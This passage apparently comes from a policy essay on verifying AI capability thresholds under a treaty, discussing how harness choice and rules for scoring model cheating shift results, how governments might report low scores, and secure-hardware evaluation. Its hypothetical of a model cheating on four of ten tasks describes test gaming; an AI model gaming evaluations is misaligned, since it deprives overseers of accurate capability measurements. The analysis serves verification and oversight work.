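One such condition is the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and carries out its moves. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a set of puzzles with a basic harness and 90 percent with one that helps it keep track of what it has already tried. If a treaty imposed heavier duties at 80 percent, the choice of harness would determine whether they applied.

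How evaluators score cheating can also affect the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. It scores 40 percent if evaluators count cheating as failure, 80 percent if they count it as success, and 67 percent if they leave those tasks out. If capability is measured by the length of tasks a model completes at least half the time, tasks of this length would be within the model's reach under the last two rules but not the first.

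A government could report the lower score without lying. If the treaty allowed both methods and the government disclosed which one it used, reporting the lower score would be statistical management, like choosing a convenient accounting method for national income. It would be understating if the treaty asked for the government's best estimate of the model's ability and the government knew the lower score was too low.

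The treaty could reduce this freedom by specifying the harness, the time allowed and the rule on cheating, but a fixed harness may become a poor measure as developers find better ways to use their models. The drafters could instead require the highest score from any reasonable method, but a developer that wanted to stay in a lower tier would have little reason to look for better methods.

Independent evaluators could look for hidden capabilities if they had enough access. Scher and Thiergart describe how secure hardware might let evaluators test a model without copying it and confirm that it is the same one the developer uses. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. But current chips may not withstand tampering by a powerful state.

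A high score earned without cheating proves that a model can do the tasks, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong method. It is therefore easier for inspectors to show that a state's models have crossed a capability threshold than for the state to prove that they have not. Outsiders can test any model that a company offers to the public, but those tests reveal nothing about models that a government keeps for its own use.
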